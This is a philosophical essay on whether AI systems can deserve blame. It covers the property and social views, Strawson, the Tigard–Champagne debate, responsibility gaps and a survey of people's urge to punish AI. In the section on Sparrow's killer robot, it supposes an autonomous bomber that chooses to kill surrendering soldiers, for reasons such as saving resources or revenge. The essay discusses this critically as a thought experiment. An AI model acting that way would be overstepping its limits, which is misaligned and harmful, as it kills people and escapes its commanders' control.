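# Can machines be blamed? The property view and the social view

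## Blame and the two views of who can be blamed

Blame is a negative response to someone for what they did. It may be a judgment, an emotion such as resentment, or a change in how one treats the person. Philosophers who study blame have mostly considered humans and, if they mentioned machines at all, used them as examples of things nobody could sensibly blame. AI systems are less clear examples because they sort patients, screen job applicants and drive cars, they sometimes do harm, and people get angry at them.

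In 2018 a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. People there later attacked other self-driving cars, some with rocks and knives. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) cites the attacks as an extreme public reaction to harm from an automated system. Some of the attackers were probably angry at the companies behind the cars, which is easy to understand. But a bystander might be angry at the car itself, as one might be at a drunk driver. Is that anger a mistake? If so, is it a mistake about the car, about what blame is, or only about whether blaming the car does any good?

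### What blame is

People blame a hurricane for wrecking a harbour and a cat for knocking over a vase. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) distinguishes this causal blame from interpersonal blame, which we give up when we forgive someone. We still think the person we forgive caused the damage. The Arizona car is at least partly to blame in the causal sense. The argument about machines concerns interpersonal blame, and philosophers disagree about what that is.

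Some philosophers take blame to be a judgment. In 1961, J. J. C. Smart compared praise and dispraise to grading apples at the supermarket, and held that blame gives a low grade and also implies that the person is responsible for it. In Pamela Hieronymi's later version, the judgment is that someone has shown ill will. But people can make such judgments without blaming anyone. A criminal may see that a partner's crime was wrong and still admire the partner for pulling it off. Gary Watson complained that on such accounts blamers are mainly "moral clerks", recording faults from a distance.

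P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) is the usual starting point for those who take blame to be an emotion. Strawson used the term "reactive attitudes" for responses such as resentment, indignation and gratitude to the good or ill will that others show. Later writers use "quality of will" for the degree of good will, ill will or indifference that a person's action expresses. R. Jay Wallace holds that blaming someone requires feeling resentment or indignation, or guilt when blaming oneself. That seems to rule out blaming Nero for the burning of Rome, since hardly anyone today resents him. Wallace can answer that people judge Nero blameworthy without blaming him.

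T. M. Scanlon instead explains blame in terms of relationships. On his account, to blame a friend is to judge that the friend has done something that impairs the friendship, and to revise one's intentions and attitudes accordingly. Wallace objects that this "leaves the blame out of blame". David Shoemaker and Manuel Vargas identify blame by its function, which is to signal the blamer's commitment to certain norms, whatever form the blame takes. Their account has difficulty with silent grudges, which signal nothing to anyone. Brink and Nelkin, in *The Nature and Significance of Blame*, try to identify a core common to all cases, an aversive attitude towards the target that rests on a belief that the target is blameworthy. Angry words and demands for an apology are normal expressions of this core.

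Whether a machine can be blamed depends partly on which of these accounts we accept. If blame is a response to ill will, there is nothing to blame in a car that has no will. On Scanlon's account, the blamer must have the right sort of relationship with the car, and the relationship Scanlon uses to explain blame between strangers holds among rational agents. A user who stops trusting a chatbot after it misleads her has changed how she deals with it, but she would do the same with an unreliable thermometer. The signalling account allows blame of machines most easily. Other people can be the audience for the signal, so a man who shouts at the car can declare his commitment to the safety of pedestrians whether or not the car understands anything. For Brink and Nelkin, his shouting is blame only if he believes that the car deserves it.

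### Deserving blame, making sense of it, and doing it

Someone who says "you can't blame a machine" could mean three different things: that the machine isn't blameworthy, that blaming it makes no sense, or that no one should blame it.

Someone is blameworthy if they deserve blame, or are a fitting object of it, whether or not anyone blames them. A more basic question is whether it makes sense to blame them at all. An innocent defendant is not blameworthy, but he is a candidate for blame, so the prosecutor who accuses him is not confused in the way that someone who reproaches an earthquake is. The entry on blame in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy excludes earthquakes and mosquitoes from the class of candidates and treats children and psychopaths as the hard cases.

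Whether to blame someone, all things considered, is a separate question from whether they are blameworthy. A hypocrite may lack the standing to blame someone who deserves it, and Brink and Nelkin point out that blaming the blameworthy can be counterproductive. Conversely, if the stakes are high enough, the good that blame would do could perhaps justify it even when the usual conditions for blame aren't met.

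Arguments about AI often address all of this at once. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that algorithms lack the understanding that moral responsibility requires, so they are not blameworthy. She also argues that locking a robot in a cell would not punish it, because a thing that feels and values nothing loses nothing by confinement. This argument is about whether the response makes sense. Finally, she warns that if people blame algorithms, the humans behind them will escape blame, which would be a reason to hold back even if the algorithms were blameworthy. Any of these arguments could succeed even if the others fail. If blaming cars made the roads safer, that would be a reason to blame them, but not evidence that they deserved it.

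### The property view

The names for the two sides of the dispute are recent. In *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, Tigard (2021) contrasted responsibility as an objective property with responsibility as a process, in which holding someone responsible comes before their being responsible. Two years later, Lima and colleagues wrote of a "property view" and a "social view" of blame, citing Steve Torrance and Véliz for the first and Mark Coeckelbergh and Tigard for the second.

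In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon trace the disagreement back to Strawson. They write that before 1962, philosophers commonly assumed that the facts about who is responsible don't depend on our practice of holding people responsible, and that we hold people responsible correctly when we get those facts right. Strawson argued the reverse, that the practice determines who is responsible.

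Defenders of the property view hold the older position that only a target with certain capacities can properly receive blame, whatever others think of it. Champagne argues in *The Mandatory Ontology of Robot Responsibility* that you become a murderer when you murder someone, regardless of when or whether anybody calls you one. Another of Champagne's examples is weaker. A woman in Quebec worked as a hospital nurse for twenty years before health officials found no evidence that she had a nursing degree. Champagne takes the alarm that followed to show that people care whether a nurse is real, however well she performs. But a nurse is real largely because a licensing body has made her one, so the impostor largely lacked a social status, which is the kind of thing the social view appeals to.

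The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists the conditions that most analyses of human responsibility share: a causal connection to the outcome, with some control over it; knowledge of the possible consequences; and freedom to choose. Writers on machines have added to these conditions and made them more specific. Deborah Johnson requires intentional agency. She argues that a computer has no mental states of its own, and that any purposes its workings serve are those of its designers and users. Hakli and Mäkelä focus on control, and argue that a robot whose capacities result from engineering and programming cannot have the autonomy that a moral agent needs. Bernd Carsten Stahl requires moral understanding, which he thinks takes more than processing sentences about right and wrong. One has to belong to the form of life in which such sentences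 mean something.

For Véliz, whether a machine can be blamed depends on sentience, the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. Her "moral zombie" is a creature that behaves exactly as a moral agent would but feels nothing. It could give to charity or betray a friend, but she argues that it could not understand what it is to hurt someone, because that takes some acquaintance with pain, and that it could not act for moral reasons, because it values nothing. In 2021 she had in mind software that picks job candidates or finds customers for expensive, low-quality colleges, and her remark that one cannot persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons fits present-day chatbots rather badly. Her answer is that a reason has to matter to the one who responds to it, and nothing matters to a machine. That may be right, but it means her argument depends entirely on sentience and not on how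 well the machine converses.

The property view does not by itself exclude machines. Daniel Dennett held that moral responsibility requires the ability to have beliefs about one's own beliefs and desires. In 1997 he thought that the fictional computer HAL 9000 would qualify, and that engineers might build something like it.

### The social view and its versions

The social view holds that blame is part of a social practice, and that this practice, more than the target's inner nature, determines whom people can properly blame. The view includes several independent claims.

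The boldest version of the social view is that holding an agent responsible makes it responsible. Oimann and Tollon claim that an agent is responsible for an outcome if and only if people typically hold that agent responsible for it. One objection is that small children would not become morally responsible just because most people began to hold them responsible. Defenders usually reply that the response must also be fitting, meaning that there is a distinctive sort of pro tanto reason (one that other reasons can outweigh) to feel the emotion towards this target.

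The reply handles the case of children, but it makes the social view much more like the property view. Something has to make resentment of a toddler unfitting, and the obvious candidates are facts about the toddler, such as how little it understands or controls. Someone who holds the social view can accept this and insist that such facts matter only because of the way human responses work. Even so, resentment of a robot could be unfitting for much the same reasons that the robot could fail to be blameworthy on the property view.

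A more modest claim is that blaming machines serves good purposes, such as correcting behaviour. Stahl, though a sceptic who denies that computers understand anything, argues for ascribing "quasi-responsibility" to them because doing so serves social purposes. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders compare artificial agents to dogs. People correct a dog that damages property without thinking it morally responsible, and they could likewise censure a badly behaved program by modifying or deleting it. This doesn't require the program to deserve anything, so the claim concerns whether to blame machines and leaves open whether they are blameworthy.

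Coeckelbergh bases blame largely on appearance. People can extend their reactive attitudes to machines that appear blameworthy, whatever goes on inside them. The weakness of this version is that manufacturers control appearances. Champagne observes that painting an angry face on a missile is enough to make it seem to "hunt" its target, and that companies increasingly build robots to look and sound human because the likeness stirs people's sentiments. If appearance were enough for blame, a cosmetic change to the casing could make an innocent machine guilty.

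The last version starts from social roles. A role carries standards, and whoever or whatever fills it can fall short of them. John Sullins would count a robot nurse as a full moral agent if it could carry out a human nurse's duties without anyone directly controlling it, and if it showed an understanding of its responsibilities in the health care system. He combines the social view with the property view, since he also requires autonomy and behaviour that looks intentional. Still, the idea about roles is a natural one, and some participants in the experiments of Lima and colleagues seem to have shared it, treating machines as filling positions in a hospital or a firm where harmful decisions call for blame.

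People who hold the social view can still oppose blaming machines, just as people who hold the property view can accept it. Joanna Bryson gives a thoroughly social definition of a moral agent, as something that a society deems responsible for its actions. But she argues that societies have a choice in the matter, and she sees no coherent reason for them to create machines that would compete with people for that status.

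Tigard's position is harder to classify than its label suggests. He presents the two views as ends of a spectrum and wants to "avoid coming down definitively in favor of either extremity". Champagne quotes this line in order to reject it, arguing that any successful ascription of blame arrives at the objective view and that this view is not an extreme. Tigard also separates his account from Coeckelbergh's, saying that his relies less on how machines appear and more on human attitudes and interactions within the moral community.

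Tigard can stay between the two views because he adopts Shoemaker's division of responsibility into attributability, answerability and accountability. Suppose a surgeon rushes an operation to catch a flight. The act is attributable to her because it expresses what she values, she is answerable for it because the patient can ask for her reasons, and she is accountable because the hospital may suspend her. A program that ranks job applicants may fit some of these kinds of responsibility better than others. It may supply reasons on request, though Champagne warns that the component that writes the explanation need not be the one that did the ranking. Its owner can retrain it or switch it off, which resembles a sanction. It is much harder to believe that its rankings express anything it values. Tigard grants that holding machines responsible in such partial ways will fall short of the robust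 responsibility that people ascribe to one another.

### The responsibility gap

Whether machines can be blamed matters more when no human can be. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that this is the case for a growing class of machine actions, and he called the problem the responsibility gap. People ordinarily hold someone responsible only if that person had enough control over what happened and could have known what might follow. A machine that learns from experience may act in ways that its makers neither chose nor could foresee, so it seems unfair to blame them. The machine caused the harm, but on the standard theories it is not enough of an agent to be responsible for it, which leaves the victim with nobody to hold responsible.

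This differs from the older "problem of many hands", in which responsibility is hard to assign because many people share it. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Investigators found software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and a failure to follow up reports of accidents, and concluded that it was hard to place the blame on a single person. But many of the people involved could have acted differently. Matthias claims that with learning machines, everyone involved may have lacked the control that blame requires.

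Philosophers have answered him in several ways. Some say that, on closer inspection, the makers or users did meet the usual conditions, and Johnson adds that whether there is a gap at all depends on human choices. Others would treat these harms as accidents and consider the urge to find a culprit misguided. Still others propose changing the conditions. This makes the social view attractive, because if practice settles who is responsible, people can adapt the practice. Tigard followed his article with another, *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*.

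Oimann and Tollon sorted seven authors by what they say about the gap and what they take responsibility to be. Everyone who believed in the gap held that facts about responsibility are independent of people's responses. Among those who denied it, some agreed about that independence and others thought that practice comes before those facts. Nobody combined the social view with belief in a gap. However, seven authors is a small sample, and Oimann and Tollon relied on textual markers, counting words such as "autonomy" and "control" towards the property side. The missing combination is also easy to imagine. If software killed someone and nobody in a community could settle whom to resent for it, that community would have a gap by the standards of its own practice.

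## The traveller accused of spying, and whether being blamed can make anyone blameworthy

In 2021 the *Cambridge Quarterly of Healthcare Ethics* published Tigard's article on holding machines responsible, a critical commentary by Champagne, and a short reply from Tigard. Tigard and Champagne disagree about whether blaming someone or something can ever make it blameworthy. Tigard's argument relies heavily on Strawson.

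### Strawson's argument

Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment*, a 1962 lecture published the following year, is about determinism, roughly the thesis that earlier causes settle everything people do. The philosophers he called pessimists thought that if determinism is true, nobody really deserves blame. Those he called optimists thought blame would still be justified, because blaming and punishing people improves their behaviour either way. Strawson agreed with the pessimists that the optimists' account left out something vital, but he thought they were wrong to fill the gap with an obscure kind of freedom that determinism would rule out.

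Strawson thought this left out how much people mind about one another's attitudes. A man who treads on your hand while trying to help you may hurt you as much as one who does it out of contempt, but you will resent the second man far more. Strawson then identified two kinds of plea that make resentment go away. Excuses such as "he didn't know" or "he was pushed" clear the man of this injury, but he remains someone you could resent for another. Pleas such as "he's only a child", which later writers call exemptions, change how you see him altogether. You stop resenting him and take what Strawson called the objective attitude, seeing him as someone to manage, train, cure or avoid. You may still fear, pity or even love him, and you can fight or negotiate with him, but you can't quarrel or reason with him.

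Determinism supports neither kind of plea. It doesn't imply that people only hurt each other by accident, and it can't imply that everyone is abnormal. Strawson thought that it gives us no reason to take the objective attitude towards everybody either. He thought that human beings couldn't keep this up, and that if they could choose, they should decide by weighing what human life would gain and lose, which doesn't depend on whether determinism is true.

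Strawson compared this commitment to our habit of learning from experience. We didn't choose that habit and can't justify it from outside, but we can still criticise a particular inference. In the same way, we can ask whether this man deserves resentment for this injury. But Strawson wrote that questions of justification "are internal to the structure", so we can't step outside all such attitudes and ask whether they are justified as a whole.

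It is not obvious that any of this supports the view that machines can be blamed. Strawson was defending attitudes that people already have towards each other, not the extension of those attitudes to a new kind of thing. People already deal with most machines by managing, training or avoiding them. And Strawson explained why some people are exempt by mentioning facts about them, for instance that they live in a world of delusion or have no moral sense. But he thought that children move gradually from being exempt to being open to blame, and that parents spend years dealing with them somewhere in between. He also warned that these attitudes take different forms in different cultures, and that his own descriptions probably reflected his time and place. So he left some room to argue that who is exempt could change.

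### Tigard's extension to machines

Tigard grants that on what he calls the natural picture, only fully functioning adult humans are moral agents. If responsibility required such agency, machines could not be responsible. But he takes from Strawson the idea that our attitudes and practices come first, and he argues that they are adaptable enough to include some AI systems.

His reasons for adapting them mostly concern people. Treating some machines as moral subjects, and perhaps as something like moral agents, may encourage healthy moral development in humans and help them keep caring about each other. He cites a Google voice assistant feature meant to make users more polite, and Kant's idea that cruelty to animals leads to cruelty to people. He also notes that we fine corporations, although a corporation is unlikely to respond to punishment as a person should.

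These are optimists' reasons, and Strawson's complaint about the optimists applies to them. He insisted that our moral practices express our attitudes and don't merely regulate behaviour. A father who scolds the vacuum cleaner to teach his children manners needn't resent it, and if he doesn't, he isn't holding it responsible in Strawson's sense. Tigard admits that accounts of responsibility based on good consequences will leave some philosophers unsatisfied. To get further, he must claim that genuine reactions to a machine, and not only useful pretences, can help to make it responsible. Champagne's traveller is a counterexample to that claim.

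### The traveller and the briefcase

Champagne asks you to imagine that officials detain you on holiday in China, charge you with espionage and demand to know where a secret briefcase is. You truthfully say you have no idea, but a spy would say the same. State television reports your capture and your failure to cooperate, and over a billion people blame you, but you still lack the mental states that would make you blameworthy.

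Champagne argues that robots are in the same position. They lack the mental states that would make them blameworthy, even if their replies are indistinguishable from those of a capable adult. If the attitudes surrounding a robot could still make it responsible, then by analogy, you would come to know where the briefcase is if enough people blamed you. That is absurd, so holding someone responsible doesn't make them responsible, and blaming a robot can't make up for the mental states it lacks.

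The argument skips a step when it reaches the absurdity. People who hold the social view think that blame produces responsibility, or helps to, not that it produces knowledge. To get from "blame can't make you know" to "blame can't make you blameworthy", Champagne needs the premise that your blameworthiness depends on what you know. That premise is very plausible for spying, but it is also what defenders of the property view claim. The traveller's obvious innocence supports Champagne's conclusion better than the absurdity about the briefcase does. If the traveller is innocent, an agent can't be responsible simply because people typically hold it responsible, and the boldest version of the social view is false.

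It is less clear that the result carries over to robots. In Strawson's terms, the traveller has an excuse, because he is an ordinary adult whom people could properly blame for other things, but they are mistaken about this act. Champagne's robot would need an exemption, because Champagne thinks it lacks the mental states for any act at all. A community might have a say in who is exempt without having a say in who has an excuse. For example, societies decide, within limits, the age at which a teenager answers for a theft as an adult would, but they can't make it true by agreement that a particular teenager took the bicycle.

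Champagne cites a 2009 article by Kenneth Himma for the claim that robots lack the relevant mental states, and doesn't argue for it himself here. If some future machine had those states, the traveller's case would give us no reason to withhold blame from it.

### Whether the social view can clear the traveller

A defender of the social view can reply that the billion viewers are wrong by their own standards. They blame the traveller because they believe he spied. Their practice already includes the excuse "he didn't know" and ways of checking, such as looking for the briefcase or catching the real spy. If the truth came out, most would drop the blame and some would be embarrassed. On this version of the view, who is blameworthy depends on the whole practice, including its excuses and rules of evidence, and not on how many people blame someone at a particular moment.

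Champagne would answer that a practice with such standards already tracks properties. The excuse works because the traveller really didn't know, and that was true before anyone checked. He writes that "we expect our best 'holding' practices to track real features", and the appeal to standards seems to concede this.

The social view can accept that everyone who blames the traveller may be wrong because of a fact about him. In football, a whole stadium can shout that a player is offside and be wrong, because it depends on where he was standing. Yet where he was standing matters only because football has an offside rule. Similarly, the traveller's ignorance can be a fact about him and still matter to blame only because resentment is a response to what people know and intend. His case is a good objection to deciding blame by how many people blame someone, but a careful defender of the social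 view will acquit him, as will a defender of the property view.

Champagne's view and the social view have different implications if the practice of blaming changes. If the community decides that ignorance no longer excuses anyone, Champagne can say that the community now blames innocent people. A defender of the social view seems to have to say that the traveller has become blameworthy, which is hard to believe.

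Benjamin De Mesel, in *Being and Holding Responsible* (2021), tries to reconcile the two sides by reading Strawson's claim as one about meaning. If English speakers began to call chairs "tables", the word would change its meaning, but no chair would become a table. Similarly, our practices might settle what "blameworthy" means, while facts about the traveller settle whether he is blameworthy. If a community dropped the excuse of ignorance, it would be using the word in a new sense, and the traveller would still not be blameworthy in the old one.

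When people call an AI system blameworthy, they may be applying the word in its present sense to a new case, or they may be starting to use it in another sense. If they are using the present sense, the fact that many people agree is no evidence that they are right. If they are changing the sense, Champagne has less to object to than he seems to think, since he says we are free to coin new concepts for our new creations and doubts only that such concepts would catch on.

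Oimann and Tollon recommend a different compromise, Michael McKenna's account of responsibility as a kind of conversation. McKenna thinks we can't understand either being responsible or holding people responsible without the other, but he denies that holding people responsible is more basic. Oimann and Tollon hope this would at least help the two sides find out where they disagree.

### The impostor nurse and hidden differences

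If good practices track real features, somebody must be able to detect those features. New evidence could clear the traveller, but it is harder to say what evidence would show that a robot lacks the mental states that blame requires. Champagne holds that even a perfect copy of human behaviour wouldn't settle whether a machine has a mind. He compares the question to the debate about qualia, the raw feel of tastes and colours, which he says contribute nothing to how thought works. If what robots lack is like that, nobody could find out which machines lack it, and improving our practices wouldn't help us track it.

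Champagne's case of the impostor nurse in Quebec suggests that he has something easier to detect in mind. She had worked in several departments, including the operating room, and nobody could point to evidence that she was incompetent. An official noticed only that the age implied by her licence number didn't match her real age. The president of the province's order of nurses still called the case very serious, because she "could have committed acts that could have had serious consequences for patients". Champagne draws attention to the "could have". In an endnote he adds that a difference is negligible only if it could make no practical difference in any conceivable future, and that no robotic duplicate of a person meets this standard.

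That is a sensible worry about whether to trust a robot, since twenty years of good behaviour don't prove that it has whatever it would need in a situation that hasn't come up yet. But whether it can be blamed is a different question. Although the impostor was not a real nurse, she was a moral agent, so people could blame her for the deception without any philosophical difficulty.

Champagne also appeals to science fiction. *Star Trek: The Next Generation* spent a whole episode establishing whether Data, an android, deserves blame and praise, but never did so for Worf, an alien. Champagne infers that people have strong intuitions in favour of "fleshy tissue", and says flesh matters even if we don't yet know why. Flesh is not a mental state, so this doesn't fit well with the traveller argument, according to which robots lack mental states. People may favour flesh because every mind they have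 been sure of so far has had a body of flesh, in which case flesh is only a sign of a mind. Or they may be prejudiced, in which case their intuition is no better as evidence than the opinion of the billion viewers.

### Meriting anger

A position between Champagne's and the boldest social view holds that to be blameworthy is to merit a human response such as anger. Shoemaker defends it in *Response-Dependent Responsibility* (2017) as a development of Strawson, while acknowledging that it is the feature of Strawson's essay that most people reject. He thinks blameworthiness is related to anger in much the same way as being funny is related to amusement. A good joke is still funny when nobody laughs, and people may laugh at a bad one because their boss told it. But puns and pratfalls have little in common except that they merit amusement, so creatures with no sense of humour would have trouble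 seeing why we group them together.

Heyndels and De Mesel, in *On Shoemaker's Response-Dependent Theory of Responsibility* (2018), note that the claim concerns only blameworthiness in the sense of accountability, and only the emotion that Shoemaker calls agential anger. Someone could accept it and still think that answerability, for example, works differently.

This position easily explains why the traveller isn't blameworthy. A billion people are angry with him, but given what he did and what he knew, he doesn't merit their anger. Shoemaker can add that for creatures with quite different emotions, other facts might have made someone blameworthy.

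On Shoemaker's account, people's frequent anger at machines doesn't show that any machine is blameworthy, because the machine has to merit the anger. The account has no preset list of required capacities, so a critic can't exclude a machine just by pointing out that it lacks free will or consciousness. The critic has to show that anger at something without them is misplaced, which isn't difficult for many machines. The relevant anger is closer to what you feel when someone has treated you as if you didn't count than to irritation at a jammed printer. If that is what the anger is about, a machine merits it only if it can disregard people in the relevant way, and whether it can is a fact about the machine. We therefore still have to examine how the machine works, though for a different reason from Champagne's. Shoemaker's account also avoids Coeckelbergh's difficulty with appearances, since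 giving a robot a new face would change only how often people get angry with it.

Critics of such accounts object that people can be slightly more or less responsible, while anger may not vary finely enough to match such small differences. If it doesn't, anger can't determine how responsible someone is. Defenders reply that our emotions do vary this finely. The issue matters more for machines than for most people, because Tigard wants to ascribe only partial responsibility to machines.

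### Tigard's answer

Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Agents in Natural Moral Communities*, answers Champagne mainly by moderating his own position. He explains that he used the two "extremes" only to draw the distinction clearly, and he doubts that many theorists hold either. He repeats that machines fall short of full human responsibility, but maintains that moral responsibility is found primarily in the relationships of the "natural moral community", and that such communities now contain artificial agents.

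Tigard also points to Champagne's claim that once a jury has found someone guilty, that person "is (and thus was) guilty". He thinks this sounds as if the verdict creates the guilt, which would help the social view. Read literally, the claim does imply that. If a careful Chinese court convicted the traveller, he would be guilty according to the sentence about juries but innocent according to the argument about the briefcase. But Champagne said he was assuming a proper method of inquiry, and added that human judgment is always fallible. He probably meant that a sound verdict identifies guilt that already existed.

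Champagne also claimed that the objective view of responsibility has been around too long for anyone to dislodge it easily, and predicted that people may go on demanding real agency. Tigard replies that the enormous influence of Strawson's essay shows this claim to be mistaken. The reply is weak because Champagne was talking about human culture, and Strawson has mostly influenced philosophers. Even then, if Shoemaker is right, most philosophers reject the part of Strawson's view that Tigard needs.

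Champagne and Tigard end up closer than the tone of their exchange suggests. Champagne agrees that our wish to foster moral development in humans gives us reasons to treat some AI systems as if they were moral subjects, but he thinks there are limits. We could build maximum-security prisons where robot guards watched over robot inmates who displayed boredom and remorse, but that would be an expensive way to soothe our feelings. They still disagree about whether treating a machine as if it were responsible ever amounts to a kind of responsibility. Champagne, who compares it to fool's gold, thinks it never does, while Tigard thinks it can, in a partial way.

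One of the cases Tigard cites is a 2016 news report in which a mother said that a security robot at a Stanford shopping centre had injured her sixteen-month-old son. Suppose that she was angry with the robot, and that its owners took it off patrol and reprogrammed it. Tigard could describe this as a community holding one of its artificial members accountable. But people might also be angry with an escalator that had caught a child's foot, and its owners would switch it off and repair it, yet hardly anyone would call the escalator partly responsible. To explain the difference, Tigard could point to something about the robot, perhaps that it detects people and is supposed to steer around them, but then he would be relying on its properties. He could instead point to how shoppers treat the robot, if they greet it or talk to it, but people also talk to their cars.

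## The war robot, and whether a target of blame must be able to feel

Unlike the security robot at Stanford, which presumably didn't mean to hurt the child, the machine that Sparrow (2007) imagines in *Killer Robots* kills deliberately. An uncrewed aircraft controlled by a sophisticated AI bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the machine knows what will happen and has reasons for doing it. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or perhaps it wants revenge for robots that the enemy destroyed. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

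Sparrow asks who should face the charge here. He holds that a war can be fought justly only if someone can answer for the deaths it causes. He thinks an army that kills without anyone taking responsibility treats its enemies like vermin, and that the families of the dead are entitled to know who made the decision and why. He concludes that it is wrong to use such a weapon if nobody can properly answer for what it does.

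### The programmer, the commander and the machine

Sparrow agrees that the weapon's designers are to blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the army accepted the risk. More importantly, like Matthias, he thinks it unfair to blame programmers for what a learning machine later does, just as it would be unfair to blame parents for what their children do after leaving home.

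Sparrow argues that the more a weapon really decides for itself, the less fair it is to hold the commander who sent it out responsible for the decision. When an officer orders an artillery barrage and some shells land off target, we hold him responsible for the people they kill, because he knew the risk when he gave the order. Sparrow accepts this reasoning for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But the bomber chose its target, and treating that choice like a stray shell ignores what made the weapon "smart."

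That leaves the machine. Sparrow takes holding someone morally responsible to mean regarding them as a proper object of blame or praise, and therefore of punishment or reward. So to hold the machine responsible, we must at least be able to imagine punishing it. If the army paid it wages to spend on its own projects, a court could dock them. The army could also lock it up, give it electric shocks through its damage sensors, or destroy it. But Sparrow argues that none of this would be punishment unless the machine suffered in a way that we find morally compelling. A bereaved relative who asks whether it has suffered enough won't be satisfied to hear that its unoiled gears are causing friction, or that it has missed its online chess. He adds that if we had really punished the machine and later found out that another aircraft had dropped the bomb, we would have seriously wronged the machine and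 would owe it recompense.

A machine that met this standard would be a full moral person. We would have to grieve for it as we do for human soldiers, which would defeat the purpose of sending robots to war. Sparrow believes no machine will ever meet the standard. Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, calls the resulting difficulty the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection to military robots.

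The name fits because the argument is mainly about punishment, and someone can be blameworthy even when punishing them is impossible. A human pilot who bombs surrendering soldiers and then dies in a crash on the way home can't be punished, but he is still guilty. Sparrow could answer that the pilot, unlike the machine, was the kind of thing that can suffer punishment. He would then have to explain why only that kind of thing can be guilty. If blame is a judgment about ill will, it isn't obvious why the target has to be able to suffer. Sparrow's argument works better against accountability, which involves sanctions, than against attributability or answerability.

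Sparrow's case for excusing the commander is also open to doubt. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their officers don't control what they do, but too young to be responsible for it. Yet most people would blame a commander who hands a ten-year-old a rifle for the civilians the child shoots, and would blame him more because nobody could control the child. Sparrow objects that this makes an officer answer entirely for things he couldn't control. But the officer did control whether to send the child, just as an officer who knows that a weapon might massacre prisoners controls whether to use it. Perhaps he deserves blame for recklessness and not for murder, which is less blame than the massacre seems to call for.

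### The retribution gap

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), Danaher raises a similar problem for robots in everyday life. He distinguishes compensation from punishment. If a delivery robot breaks your leg, the law can make its manufacturer pay whether or not anyone was at fault, or an insurance fund can cover the cost, but neither identifies a culprit to punish.

Danaher argues that people who suffer harm look for someone who deserves punishment. As robots take on more work, they will cause more harm. But the robots won't be culpable, and often their makers won't be either. People will then want to punish someone when nobody deserves it, which Danaher calls the retribution gap.

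The psychological part of the argument has some support. Danaher cites evidence that all human societies punish, and that people in experiments will pay to punish those who break a group's norms. In studies by Carlsmith and Darley, people who said they favoured deterrence often still punished according to what they thought the offender deserved. The robot's makers may not be criminally guilty, because guilt usually requires intention, recklessness or gross negligence, and programmers whose system learns to do something unexpected may have shown none of these. Even where they share some blame, it can be divided among so many people that each person's share is very small compared with a death, which is known as the problem of many hands.

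Danaher admits that this gap is odd. Retributivists think that wrongdoers should suffer because they deserve it, and only as much as they deserve. If nobody deserves to suffer for what the robot did, then nobody is escaping deserved punishment. The gap is between people's desire to punish someone and what retributivists think is right. Danaher worries that it might lead people to make scapegoats of programmers, or to lose faith in the courts and take revenge themselves. He also sees an opportunity for opponents of retribution, since a public that keeps failing to find a culprit may be more willing to listen to them.

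One proposal for closing the gap is to announce in advance that a company's senior managers will be held responsible for what its robots do, as generals are for their troops. Danaher recalls the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, who was tried and executed for atrocities his soldiers committed in the Philippines. Communications had broken down, and he allegedly didn't know what they were doing. Many people think the verdict was unjust. A rule like this would ensure that someone stands trial, even if that person doesn't deserve to be punished.

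People could instead take their anger out on the robot. In the sitcom *Fawlty Towers*, Basil Fawlty thrashes his car with a branch when it breaks down. Danaher accepts that people might treat robots the same way and feel better for it, but says they would be fooling themselves that they had found someone who deserved it. The scene is funny for much the same reason, since Basil sincerely blames the car and viewers don't think it deserves the beating.

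### Sanctions without suffering

Tigard points out that the law already punishes corporations with fines, though they can't feel. If a company can be guilty anyway, Sparrow's requirement that a target of blame be able to feel looks too strict. Danaher answers that such penalties leave people dissatisfied. After the 2008 financial crisis, many people wanted individual bankers to suffer, not just banks to pay fines. But this is evidence about what satisfies the public, and a bank may deserve its fine even if the public wants more.

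A better answer is that companies are made up of people who can feel. Semler (2025) mentions this answer in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, which argues that moral agents needn't be conscious. When a company is fined, people lose money, and the directors may feel ashamed when the fine becomes public. The bomber has nobody inside it who could lose money or feel ashamed.

Another reply to Sparrow is that punishment has purposes that don't depend on suffering. Engineers can take the bomber out of service so it can't kill again. They can retrain it and every copy of it, which should reform it more reliably than prison reforms people. An official inquiry can condemn the bombing and tell the families why it happened. The threat of a sanction might even deter the machine, since Sparrow imagines it weighing the burden of keeping prisoners. Only retribution seems to require suffering. Someone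 who doesn't think retribution is important could conclude that its absence is a weak reason to ban such weapons, particularly if they would kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do.

This reply shows that we could respond sensibly to the bombing even if the machine can't suffer. It doesn't show that we would be blaming the machine, because engineers also withdraw and redesign faulty brakes. Strawson would call this taking the objective attitude. Only the inquiry's condemnation is much like blame, and it might really be aimed at the people who sent the bomber.

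*‘Hard AI Crime’* describes a compromise between retribution and prevention called "limiting retributivism", under which the state may punish people to prevent crime, but never more than their blameworthiness allows. If a machine has no blameworthiness, the limit is zero and the state may not punish it. That seems too strong, because the limit makes most sense as a protection against unfair treatment, and it isn't clear that something that can't suffer needs that protection.

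### The urge to punish machines

In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) tested Danaher's prediction about what people will want. They recruited 3,315 US residents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Each participant read a short story about a harmful act in medicine or war. Depending on the version, the agent responsible was a human, an AI program or a robot, acting either under human supervision or completely autonomously. Participants rated, on a four-point scale from 0 to 3, how responsible the agent was, how much punishment it should receive and how aware it was of what it had done.

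Participants gave the machines an average of 1.48 for responsibility and 1.42 for punishment, compared with 2.34 and 2.41 for the humans. For awareness, the machines averaged 0.54 and the humans 1.92. Whether the machine was a program or a robot made little difference, but autonomous agents were assigned more responsibility and punishment than supervised ones. Participants also assigned responsibility and punishment to manufacturers, supervisors and others involved.

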